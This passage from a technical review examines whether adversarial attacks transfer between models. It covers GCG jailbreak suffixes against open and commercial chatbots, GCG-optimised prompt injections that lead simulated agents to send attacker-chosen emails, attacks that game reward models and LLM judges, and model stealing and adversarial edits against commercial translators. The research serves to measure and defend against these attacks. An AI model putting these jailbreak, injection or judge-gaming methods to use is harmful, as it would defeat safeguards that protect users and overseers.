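Adv-RM can optimise text so that two very similar scorers disagree sharply about it, even if they agree on ordinary text. In a synthetic test, the two reward models had the same base model and training data and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. An attack succeeded if the attacked model rated a reply above average while a stronger reward model, used as the ground truth, rated it far below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts, but on only 16% when $R_1$ and $R_2$ had equal weight.

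Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, report that an attack can transfer between LLM judges. They trained a language model to write a preamble, a short set of instructions that another LLM receives before it answers a question. The reward was the rating from 1 to 10 that a judge, Command R+, gave the answer. They kept the answering LLM fixed, and the judge never saw the preamble.

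On a set of 160 varied questions, the preambles raised the average rating of Command R7B's answers from 7.29 to 7.93. The gain was smaller for Command R, from 7.83 to 8.18, and for Llama 3.1 70B, from 8.06 to 8.22. Attacks that rewrote the finished answer or added a phrase to it were less effective for all three models. Alazraki and colleagues report that the preamble generator also worked with answering models and judges not used in its training.

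This transfer may occur because the preambles improve the answers, for instance by asking for more detail or clearer structure, rather than because the judges share a flaw. A new judge would then be right to give the answers higher scores. A phrase added to a finished answer, such as a claim that most people liked it, cannot improve the answer in this way. Human evaluators rarely flagged the answers produced with preambles as manipulated, and perplexity did not rise, but neither result shows that the answers were better. Only a comparison of quality can show whether the preambles improved the answers or just raised their scores.

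### When the judge of the attack is wrong

Researchers often use another automatic scorer to decide whether an attack succeeded, which adds that scorer's errors to the result. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $h$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured success rate is

$$m = hp + f(1-p)$$

If 10% of attacks succeed, and the judge marks 80% of these and 10% of the failures as successful, the measured success rate is 8% + 9% = 17%, and more than half of the measured successes are false positives.

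Bukharin and colleagues showed how large such errors can be by having humans and two LLMs judge the same kinds of attack. They used TextFooler, the synonym-replacement attack that ACT adapts for translation, as a comparison.

| Reward model | Attack | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
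| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

If the human verdicts are correct, DeepSeek-R1 must have counted at least 45% of TextFooler's failures against Skywork as successes. Llama 405B made the opposite error, recognising at most about 29% of Adv-RM's successes against the 70B model. These percentages are estimates, because the human figures come from about 50 examples per attack and the LLM figures from 128 prompts. The human raters could also call two replies equally good, which may explain some of the difference for TextFooler, since replacing words with synonyms changes a reply little.

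Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial replies can fool the LLM judges as well. The attack has then transferred to the judge, but the experiment counts it as a failure. In translation the opposite error can occur, because an edit that fools both Sentinel and xCOMET looks like a successful attack on the translator even if the translation is fine.

A judge can also be wrong about the quality of the edited text. The GRPO experimenters asked an unmodified copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the model they had fine-tuned, to rate how natural the rewrites were. It rated them above the originals, 87.2 to 82.0, but human raters preferred the originals. If the experimenters had relied on this judge, they would have concluded that the rewrites were harder to translate and more natural than the originals.

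### What separates edits that transfer from edits that do not

The effect of the optimisation's aim is clearest in Adv-RM, which rewards replies for making two scorers disagree and finds flaws specific to one of them. Its results are weak evidence about edits that an attacker optimises against one scorer without penalising success on others. Alazraki and colleagues used one judge and no such penalty, and their preambles did transfer, so the two studies do not conflict.

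For translation, including a translation system in the optimisation seems to help. With CometKiwi as the scorer, the GRPO rewriter found edits that humans confirmed as harmful to NLLB's translations, while the Sentinel rewriter found long sentences that CometKiwi did not penalise. The comparison would be stronger with human ratings for the Sentinel rewriter and a version of Sentinel intended for source text. The repeated "high-five" shows that including a translation system is not a complete safeguard.

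Kalikman and colleagues' results look like a counterexample, because their edits were optimised against Sentinel alone and human raters still scored the translations somewhat lower. ATO swapped tokens one at a time and could not merge sentences as the rewriter could, which may have kept it from exploiting Sentinel's bias towards long sentences. But its texts were also much less grammatical, and strange wording can harm a translation whether or not a gradient chose it. The evidence for the GRPO rewriter is stronger, because it reduced translation quality more and grammaticality much less.

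## Transfer from one language model to another

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on small open models and got GPT-3.5 to comply with 86.6% of their test requests. In a 2026 study of AI agents, edits found by the same search method worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5. The studies used different tasks, victim models and ways of counting successes, so the gap means little on its own. Comparing results for several victims within one study is more informative.

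### The 2023 claim

Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half of a set of three-token prompts optimised on GPT-2 also worked on davinci-002, a larger model. Their new claim was that a single suffix could work for many requests and on many models with safety training.

The main surrogate models were Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. Two runs with different random seeds each produced one suffix, using the summed losses of both models over 25 requests. A third run added Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B to the ensemble. Zou and colleagues then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, and sometimes used human judgement to decide.

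| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
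| At least one of these four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row gives the best-known figures, which allow up to four tries per request. The paper's text gives slightly higher values for two of them, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and replied with a request for clarification.

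Attacks on PaLM-2 had more chances to succeed than attacks on the other models. The GPT and Claude models gave one fixed reply to each input, but for PaLM-2 Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies and counted a success if any complied. Four suffixes therefore allowed up to 32 replies per request. If every reply had the same independent chance of success, the 36.1% success rate for a single suffix would correspond to about 5% per reply.

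The same suffixes worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 but almost none to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that they worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. They also suspect that a content filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before they reached the model.

The best suffix succeeded almost every time on several open models that were not used in the optimisation. On one of these, Pythia-12B, telling the model to start with "Sure, here's" worked equally well, so the optimised tokens added nothing there. Longer optimisation could make transfer worse. In the run with four surrogates, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the surrogates did not get worse.

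### The challenge from 13 open models

Meade and colleagues repeated the optimisation with three of the original sets of surrogates: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna and both Guanaco models. They optimised three suffixes for each set and averaged the results, because one lucky run can be misleading. They tested the suffixes on 13 open models, some of which also served as surrogates, using the same 25 requests as in the optimisation. A classifier called Llama-Guard judged whether each reply was harmful, and they reported the increase in harmful replies over the same requests without a suffix.

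Six of the models, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling series, had undergone preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between replies to make the preferred ones more likely. Two common forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other models had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating example replies.

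Transfer was inconsistent. The suffixes had some effect on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, neither of which had undergone preference optimisation. The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one of the Starling models. However, some transfer to OpenChat-3.5 also failed, although that model had not undergone preference optimisation either.

Meade and colleagues then optimised suffixes directly on the six preference-optimised models, singly and in pairs. These suffixes did not transfer consistently either, but many of them barely worked even on the models they were optimised on. The average gain on Llama-2-13B from suffixes optimised on that model was 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models together got no harmful replies from either. GCG therefore could not reliably break these models within its limit of 24 hours per suffix. Because many suffixes had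 little success to transfer, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the models share weaknesses.

Meade and colleagues argue that GCG fails to find good transferable suffixes in most runs, and that a suffix from one set of surrogates fails on most other models. They do not claim that no transferable suffixes exist. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had undergone preference optimisation, so such training does not always prevent transfer.

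### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

The clearest evidence for a gap between the two kinds of training comes from three models that Meade and colleagues fine-tuned from the base Llama-2-7B, which has no chat training. They trained the first on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the second on a general set of instructions with 2,000 safety examples added, and the third on examples that a language model had generated under written guidelines.

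Without a suffix, the first version gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 1.0% for the preference-optimised Starling model. Yet GCG began to break it within the first few steps, whereas it took much longer to break the preference-optimised models and often failed.

Suffixes from other models showed a similar pattern. Meade and colleagues tried 21 surrogates or sets of surrogates and reported the best result for each victim. Even the best had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling, but several worked well on fine-tuned models such as Koala-7B.

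Differences in system messages, the standing instructions given before the user's request, make the models harder to compare. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat had instructions to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco had instructions only to give helpful and polite answers. This may be why OpenChat resisted without preference optimisation. System messages cannot explain the whole gap, because Gemma resisted without one, and the three models made from Llama 2 were vulnerable even though their training had included the safety message.

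Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran a newer test with five open models in *Beyond Suffixes*. They optimised tokens at the end of 100 requests, then tried the same tokens at the front. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies. In each cell of the table, the first number is the success rate with the tokens at the end, and the second is the success rate if either position works. Cells where the surrogate is also the victim show a direct attack.

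| Surrogate | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11 / 12% | 0 / 0% | 33 / 39% | 0 / 0% | 25 / 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 / 27% | 45 / 46% | 34 / 43% | 0 / 0% | 15 / 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 11 / 13% | 1 / 1% | 94 / 94% | 0 / 0% | 19 / 63% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 25% | 4 / 5% | 44 / 59% | 40 / 41% | 24 / 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 / 12% | 1 / 1% | 34 / 44% | 0 / 0% | 91 / 97% |

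Llama 2 again resisted suffixes from other models, as did Qwen2.5, which was also trained with preference optimisation. Vicuna, which had only supervised fine-tuning, was much more vulnerable. This agrees with the gap in transfer that Meade and colleagues found. But when GCG optimised suffixes directly on the two resistant models, it succeeded on 40% of requests for Llama 2 and 45% for Qwen2.5, so neither was safe against an attacker with access to its weights.

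The second numbers for Vicuna are high mainly because of position. Moving suffixes from other models to the front added 36 to 49 percentage points. When Eddoubi and colleagues optimised the tokens at the front instead, tokens from other models succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests in that position alone. Vicuna may simply be less likely to refuse when unusual text comes first. The published comparison did not include random tokens or unedited requests, so it is uncertain how much of the effect depends on optimisation.

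DeepSeek's results raise a similar doubt. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on 20% of requests to DeepSeek, while suffixes optimised on DeepSeek itself worked on only 11%. Either the direct search did badly on this model, or DeepSeek complied with some requests regardless of the suffix. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar effect on Mistral-7B, where suffixes optimised for only 10 steps worked on 30% of requests they had not been optimised for, compared with 36% after 500 steps. Because Mistral-7B is so easy to break, it is a poor test of whether the optimisation transfers.

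Preference optimisation also seems to make attacks harder but not impossible. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a harmless rule, that a model must never output the word "purple", so that any violation was obvious. After training with DPO or a form of RLHF, the models still broke the rule under GCG, but the attack needed more tokens and steps. For one Llama model it took 100 tokens and 500 steps, rising to 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after further training on attacks. Meade and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, so some of the resistance they found may not hold against longer ones.

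### Exponentiated gradient descent

The results of Biswas and colleagues are less consistent with the gap. They optimised suffixes on Llama 2 and Vicuna with exponentiated gradient descent, then tested them on other models. Each figure below covers 200 requests, 50 from each of four benchmarks. A reply counted as harmful only if a Llama 3 classifier labelled it harmful and a second scorer gave it a high enough score.

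| Victim | Optimised on the victim | From Llama 2 | From Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.5% | | 16.5% |
| Vicuna | 31.5% | 23.0% | |
| Falcon | 50.5% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| Mistral | 60.0% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| MPT | 45.5% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | | 21.0% | 20.0% |

Suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked on 16.5% of requests to Llama 2, not far below the 20.5% for suffixes optimised on Llama 2. Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to Llama 2, and Eddoubi and colleagues found none from Vicuna. Differences in the attack method, requests, judge or system message could explain part of the disagreement, but no experiment has separated their effects.

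The choice of surrogate made almost no difference. The success rates of suffixes from Llama 2 and Vicuna differed by at most 4 percentage points on the same victim. The suffixes may exploit a weakness common to all these models. But the rates would also be similar if a victim often complied without any suffix, and Biswas and colleagues' tables do not include the compliance rate for unedited requests.

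Meade and colleagues found that, without a suffix, Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to 35% of the requests in the MaliciousInstruct benchmark. When Biswas and colleagues tested suffixes from Llama 2 on Vicuna, the suffixes succeeded on only 24% of 50 requests from that benchmark. The rate is probably lower because their judge was stricter, but Vicuna might have answered many of those requests harmfully even without the suffix. This is less likely when Llama 2 is the victim, because Meade and colleagues found that it gave no harmful replies without a suffix.

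The gap therefore tends to hold, but there are exceptions. Biswas and colleagues also report "limited success" on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models, without giving figures.

### Prompt injection against agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read a calendar or send an email. Suppose a user asks an agent when a meeting starts, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email a greeting to a stranger. This instruction is a prompt injection, and it works if the agent sends the email. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether GCG can make such instructions more effective and whether the results transfer to other models.

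The experiments used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, banking, travel booking and messaging. Each test pairs a user's task with an action the attacker wants. AgentDojo then checks whether that action took place, for example whether an email is in the outbox. This removes the judge's errors but also makes it harder for an attack to succeed, since the agent must call the right tool with the right details.

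Hofer and colleagues kept the attacker's instruction in plain English and put 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after it. The loss is low when the agent is likely to announce the action, as in "I will send the email". The search ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. The single-task version used separate tokens for every pair of tasks, while the universal version used one set that had to work for 18 training pairs from three of the environments.

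On 80 pairs, the single-task version succeeded in 23.0% of attempts on Qwen3-4B and the universal version in 24.1%. The gradient may have contributed little. In a test on two of the environments, GCG reached about 25%, while a version that chose candidate swaps at random reached about 33%. Testing candidates by running the model was evidently enough to find working edits.

The experimenters selected 20 pairs whose edits had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B, then tried these edits on seven other models. Each pair had four optimisation runs, and they tried the result of each run six times. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded.

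| Victim | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Within the Qwen3 series, roughly a quarter to a third of attempts still succeeded. On Qwen3-32B, the single-task edits kept about 40% of the success rate they had on the surrogate, Qwen3-4B, and the universal edits kept about 76%. The universal edits were optimised to work in many situations, which may have made them less dependent on details of Qwen3-4B.

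Some of this success may come from the plain instruction between the optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, an instruction without optimised tokens worked about 25% of the time in the messaging environment and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two environments. The transfer results include no such baseline for the larger Qwen models, so the share due to the optimisation is unknown.

The 7.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also hard to interpret because the universal version had only four optimisation runs, each producing one set of tokens. If one set succeeded in 31% of attempts and the other three never did, the average would be about 7.7%. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more weaknesses with Qwen than the other commercial models do, but one unusually successful set could also explain the figure.

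They conclude that these edits are largely specific to a model series, and that differences in training and architecture matter more than size. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the edits still worked on Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the surrogate. However, every victim outside the Qwen series was a commercial model with extensive safety training. Testing a weaker open model from another developer, such as Gemma, would have helped to separate the effect of a different series from that of better defences.

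*JailBound* (2026) reports results for more open models, and these suggest that defences strongly affect transfer. Jailbreak prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 36% to 57% of requests to other Qwen2.5 models and on 24% to 50% of requests to four Llama 3 models. Success rates were lowest for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Gemini's fell between theirs and those of the open models, the same order as in the agent study.

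GPT-5 also failed to carry out many injected instructions because it asked for more details before acting. Such a reply counts as a failed attack even if the model treated the injection as a real instruction. Some attacks developed directly against GPT-5 did succeed. Hofer and colleagues also tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes injections, tries them on the victim and revises them. TAP succeeded in 4.5% to 4.7% of attempts on GPT-5 and about 45% on Qwen3-4B. With the universal version of TAP, at least one attempt on GPT-5 worked for 30% of the task pairs.

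GCG has transferred just as poorly in recent tests with jailbreaks. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two commercial models with prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B. GCG's prompts succeeded on 2.0% of requests to o4-mini and 2.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts from the paper's own method, which trains a language model to write attacks, succeeded on 64.0% and 71.3%, so both models were vulnerable to some transferred jailbreaks.

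### Why the headlines conflict

The choice of victim model explains the largest differences in transfer. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a single suffix on Vicuna-7B using an improved relative of GCG. Under the same test procedure, the suffix had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar contrast between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Studies that test mainly GPT-3.5 and older open models will therefore find much stronger transfer than studies that test newer commercial models.

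The age of the victim models matters more than the date of the study. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attack before publishing it, so the companies could have blocked the published suffixes. For this reason, Meade and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from commercial models. But new suffixes still worked on GPT-3.5 in the *TAO-Attack* experiments, and Claude 2 resisted the original ones from the start. The commercial victim models in the agent study all date from 2025, and models released since then could be more or less resistant.

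Published success rates vary widely even for a single victim model. For GPT-3.5, they include 86.6% from Zou and colleagues, 82% in *TAO-Attack*, about 20% from Biswas and colleagues, and 15.5% in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025). The name GPT-3.5 covers several versions of the model, and the studies also differ in their attacks, requests and rules for counting success.

Extra attempts predictably raise success rates by a large amount. They raised the rate on PaLM-2 from 36.1% for the best single suffix to 66.0%, and trying two positions raised the rate for Llama 2's suffixes on Vicuna from 24% to 73%. Hofer and colleagues made 24 attempts per pair of tasks and reported the average. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 38% of the pairs. Real attempts are not independent, because most of the successes may fall on a few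 easy pairs, but the same results can still give very different rates depending on whether a study averages over attempts or counts pairs with at least one success.

Studies also define a successful attack differently, which can change the result. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 when they judged replies by a list of phrases that usually signal a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". Under this rule, any reply without one of the phrases counts as a success, even if it is off topic or asks what the user meant. For their main results they used Llama-Guard, which checks for harmful content. Biswas and colleagues required two automatic judges to agree, and AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the model carries out the action the attacker wanted.

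Using more surrogates helped on some victims but not all. When Zou and colleagues added the Guanaco models, the attack success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, but the rate on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. Chance may account for part of both changes, because they had only one suffix from the larger ensemble, and Meade and colleagues later found that suffixes from the same surrogates can differ greatly in how well they transfer. Meade and colleagues tested three suffixes from that ensemble and still found no consistent transfer. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a generator on suffixes from several models, reports that an earlier method's success on GPT-4o depended strongly on which models had supplied its suffixes. Hofer and colleagues used only Qwen3-4B as a surrogate and note that an ensemble might have transferred better.

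Some of the conflict is only in the wording. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* describes a GCG success rate of 17.0% on GPT-4 as "substantial" and as a sign of weaknesses shared across models. The suffixes had succeeded on only 9.0% of requests to Llama 2, and in Zou and colleagues' test GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of requests that had no suffix. If GPT-4's baseline was the same in both tests, the suffixes added about 9 percentage points.

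## Transfer between translation systems and across model types

Three years before GCG, Wallace, Stern and Song transferred gradient-based edits to commercial translation systems they could not inspect. They built their surrogate models from those systems' translations.

### Imitating a commercial translator

A model trained on a service's translations learns to translate much as the service does. Engineers use this procedure, called distillation, to compress their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation is harder for an attacker, who does not know what text the service was trained on and sees only its finished translations.

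Wallace and colleagues first tested model stealing on their own German-to-English models, which let them vary what the attacker knew. The victim was a Transformer, the standard architecture for translation, and had a BLEU score of 34.6. An imitation with the same architecture and source sentences as the victim scored 34.4. Another imitation, with a different architecture and trained only on sentences from an unrelated collection, scored 33.8 but needed three times as much data.

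Transfer depends more on whether the two models produce the same translations than on whether they are equally good. Measured against the victim's output, the first imitation's translations had a BLEU score of 69.7 and the second's had 63.2. Two Transformers that differed only in their random seeds scored 62.1 against each other. So even the badly informed imitation resembled its victim about as closely as a retrained copy would.

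They then sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public training set to Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a larger Transformer on each service's German output. On news text, every imitation scored within 0.6 BLEU points of its original. The method also worked for Nepali to English, where public systems were poor. The best public system scored 15.1, compared with 22.1 for Google and 22.0 for its imitation.

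At official prices, the English-to-German translations would have cost $12,803 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker could instead collect them through a public demo page for about $10 in machine rental. This estimate excludes the cost of training and assumes that the service does not limit free queries.

### From the imitation to the real services

Once the imitation model is trained, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box search on it, shortlisting 50 tokens for each position and testing them. In one published case, changing 100°F to 102°F in a sentence about dangerous heat made Google's German translation give the temperature as a mild 22°C (72°F).

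Wallace and colleagues tested two kinds of edit on all three services. The first, the antonym attack described earlier, tries to turn one word of the translation into its opposite. The second starts from a hostile sentence and replaces as many tokens as possible without changing the imitation model's translation. The result looks like gibberish in English, but the service may still translate it into a threat. The second attack replaced between 29% and 37% of the tokens.

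In the table, "agreement" is the BLEU score between the service's translations and the imitation's. The last two columns are shares of the edits that had already worked on the imitation.

| Service | BLEU | Imitation's BLEU | Agreement | Antonym transfer | Gibberish transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

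A random edit would seldom produce one particular wrong word, so even Bing's 12% for antonyms is probably due mostly to the optimisation. However, although the search could not insert the antonym's English equivalent or its listed synonyms, it could still change the English sentence enough to make the antonym a correct translation. Chance may play a larger part with gibberish, because about two thirds of the original tokens remain and a service may recover the original meaning despite the changes. The study has no random baseline for either attack.

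As a baseline for the imitation model, Wallace and colleagues ran the same attack on an ordinary Transformer trained on human translations, and it transferred to Google 8.8% of the time. The two surrogates had the same architecture and learned from the same English sentences, so the main difference was whether the German translations came from people or from Google. The paper calls 8.8% about half the imitation model's rate without naming the attack, but "half" fits the 17.5% for gibberish better than the 22.0% for antonyms. An attacker therefore got some transfer without querying Google, and roughly doubled it by imitating Google first.

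Services with closer imitations did not consistently show more transfer. Systran's imitation agreed most closely with its original, but Systran had the lowest transfer rate for gibberish. Three services are too few to show whether closeness and transfer are related.

The universal edits did better. One seven-token phrase, described earlier, left almost nothing of Systran's usual translations intact. Another, optimised against the Bing imitation, made Bing leave out both the phrase and whatever followed it. A sender could use this to hide a message from someone who reads only the translation. Wallace and colleagues combined ten harmless opening sentences with ten endings and checked the results by hand. Bing dropped the ending, or reduced it to punctuation, in 76 of the 100 combinations. Because the combinations reuse the same openings and endings, they provide less evidence than 100 independent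 tests would.

All these rates describe the services as they were in April 2020.

### Poisoned translations as a defence

Wallace and colleagues also proposed a defence, in which the service returns slightly different translations that are still good but teach an imitation the wrong lesson. Let $g$ be the gradient an imitation would compute when training on the normal translation $y$, and $\tilde{g}$ the gradient from an alternative translation $\tilde{y}$. The service looks for the alternative with the lowest cosine similarity:

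$$\cos(g, \tilde{g}) = \frac{g \cdot \tilde{g}}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{g} \rVert}$$

For each sentence, the service takes these steps:

1. Translate the sentence normally to get $y$.
2. Generate 100 alternatives with several search and sampling methods.
3. Discard every alternative whose BLEU score against $y$ is below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
4. Compute the gradient for each remaining alternative on ten saved training stages of a Transformer, which stand in for the unknown imitation.
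5. Return the alternative whose gradient points furthest away from $g$. If none is left, or the angle is smaller than average, return $y$.

Under these rules, the service returned the normal translation for 62% to 73% of sentences. A lower threshold lets the service mislead the attacker more but allows worse translations. The table shows the effect on agreement between the victim and imitation models and on the transfer of gibberish edits.

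| Threshold | Agreement | Gibberish transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Some transfer would remain even if the defence worked perfectly. Two Transformers trained on separate halves of the same data, neither imitating the other, had a transfer rate of 11.5%. If 11.5% is the baseline, imitation adds 26.5 percentage points, and the defence removes 5.5 to 11 of those points, or 21% to 42% of the increase.

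This defense lowers the service's own translation quality and requires more computing. In one setting, it reduced the imitation model's BLEU from 34.5 to 32.7, but it also reduced the victim model's from 34.6 to 33.8. The service must also produce 100 extra translations and compute a gradient for each, which would be a heavy burden for a free product.

The experiment favoured the defender because it used only local models, and the imitation had the same architecture as the models the service used to compute its gradients. The defence might be less effective against an imitation with a different architecture, but the study did not test this. The defence also leaves the translator's errors in place and only makes them harder to find.

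Wallace and colleagues also discuss some simpler measures. Limits on free queries slow the theft. A watermark, meaning deliberately wrong answers to a few chosen inputs, can help a company recognise a stolen model, but a thief may be able to remove it by fine-tuning. A language model could flag gibberish before the service translates it, but would not help against an edit like the change from 100°F to 102°F, which is good English.

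### Public models as surrogates

Attackers can now skip the imitation step by using an open translation model as the surrogate. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh et al.) used Marian this way and tested the edits on mBART50 and Google Translate. The table gives success rates for English to French. Success again means cutting the translation's BLEU score by more than half. The last column is for edits optimised on mBART50 itself.

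| Attack | Marian (surrogate) | mBART50 | Google Translate | Direct attack on mBART50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest words | 36.5% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Seq2Sick | 27.0% | 26.0% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| TransFool | 69.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% | 60.7% |

TransFool's rates on the two victims do not measure transfer in the strict sense, because the victim's output affects which edit is chosen. The search follows Marian's gradients, but it also runs the new sentences it finds through the victim and stops once the victim's BLEU has fallen far enough. The attack is still practical because it needs only 23 to 36 queries per sentence on mBART50. WSLS, a black-box attack that replaces words, needed more than 1,200 and succeeded less often.

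The other two attacks chose their edits without using the victim model, and those edits were almost as effective after transfer. Nearest-word edits made on Marian worked slightly more often on Google than on Marian, and more often on mBART50 than edits made on mBART50 itself. These results look far better than the 12% to 23% that Wallace and colleagues achieved for antonyms with surrogates built for the purpose.

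How success is defined explains much of the contrast. An antonym attack must cause a specific mistake, while BLEU also penalises correct translations of a changed sentence. Successful nearest-word edits against Marian changed about 25% of the tokens. By the rough estimate used earlier for TransFool, that alone would lower a faultless translator's BLEU score by about 50%, which is the threshold for success. The attack would then seem to transfer to any good translator.

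Sadrizadeh and colleagues do not consider the successful edits of the two older attacks valid, because they preserve meaning poorly. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.76 for nearest words and 0.56 for Seq2Sick, compared with 0.83 for TransFool. TransFool's successful edits changed 15% of the tokens, which by the same estimate would lower BLEU by only 34%. Real translation errors probably account for the rest of the drop, for both the victim models and Marian.

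For Marian, Sadrizadeh and colleagues also translated the French output back into English and compared the result with the sentence Marian had been given. The average BLEURT similarity was 0.81 for unedited sentences and 0.73 for edited ones. The drop suggests that Marian made more errors on the edited text, although the model that translated back into English may have added some of its own. The study does not report the mBART50 and Google scores that would have shown how many errors transferred.

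### Victims that translate into another language

Attacks can transfer even when the surrogate and the victim translate into different languages. With Marian's English-to-German model as the surrogate, Sadrizadeh and colleagues' TransFool attack succeeded on 60.5% of sentences against Marian's English-to-French model and 61.7% against mBART50. When the surrogate translated into French and the victims into German, the rates were 66.2% and 63.9%. Google's English-to-German service failed on 67.4% of sentences when the surrogate translated into French, almost the same as the 67.8% for its English-to-French service.

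The TransFool paper concludes that its attack captures failures common to different translation systems. That may be true, but the attack also queried the victim system in these runs, and changing an English sentence moves both its German and French translations away from their references. High success rates across languages are therefore weaker evidence of a shared flaw than they appear.

The classification-guided attack, ACT, has the stricter aim of changing the translation's class. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used the TextFooler version of ACT to optimise edits on Marian's English-to-French model, then tried the finished edits on two victim models without further queries. ACT does not use gradients, so the test shows how word-replacement attacks transfer in general.

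| Texts | Marian, French (surrogate) | mBART50, French | Marian, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 36.4% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| News | 22.8% | 13.9% | 14.9% |

Here the rate was lower on the victims than on the surrogate, at 74% to 89% of the surrogate's rate for film reviews and 61% to 65% for news. Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe this as moderate transfer.

The German version of Marian looks more vulnerable than mBART50, but this is only weak evidence that a shared architecture matters more than a shared output language, because each victim needs its own classifier to judge its translations. On film reviews, the German classifier was less accurate, at 80% compared with 82% for mBART50's. On news, where both classifiers were about 93% accurate, the two victims differed by only one percentage point. Some of the transfer must also come from the edits that changed the class of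 the English text itself, as noted earlier.

### From NMT systems to language models

*Vision-fused Attack* (Xue, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether edits crafted against an NMT system also harm translation by general language models. The attack replaces Chinese characters with others that look nearly the same. The paper's example is 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end"), which differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer. A reader may not notice the change, but the model receives an unrelated character.

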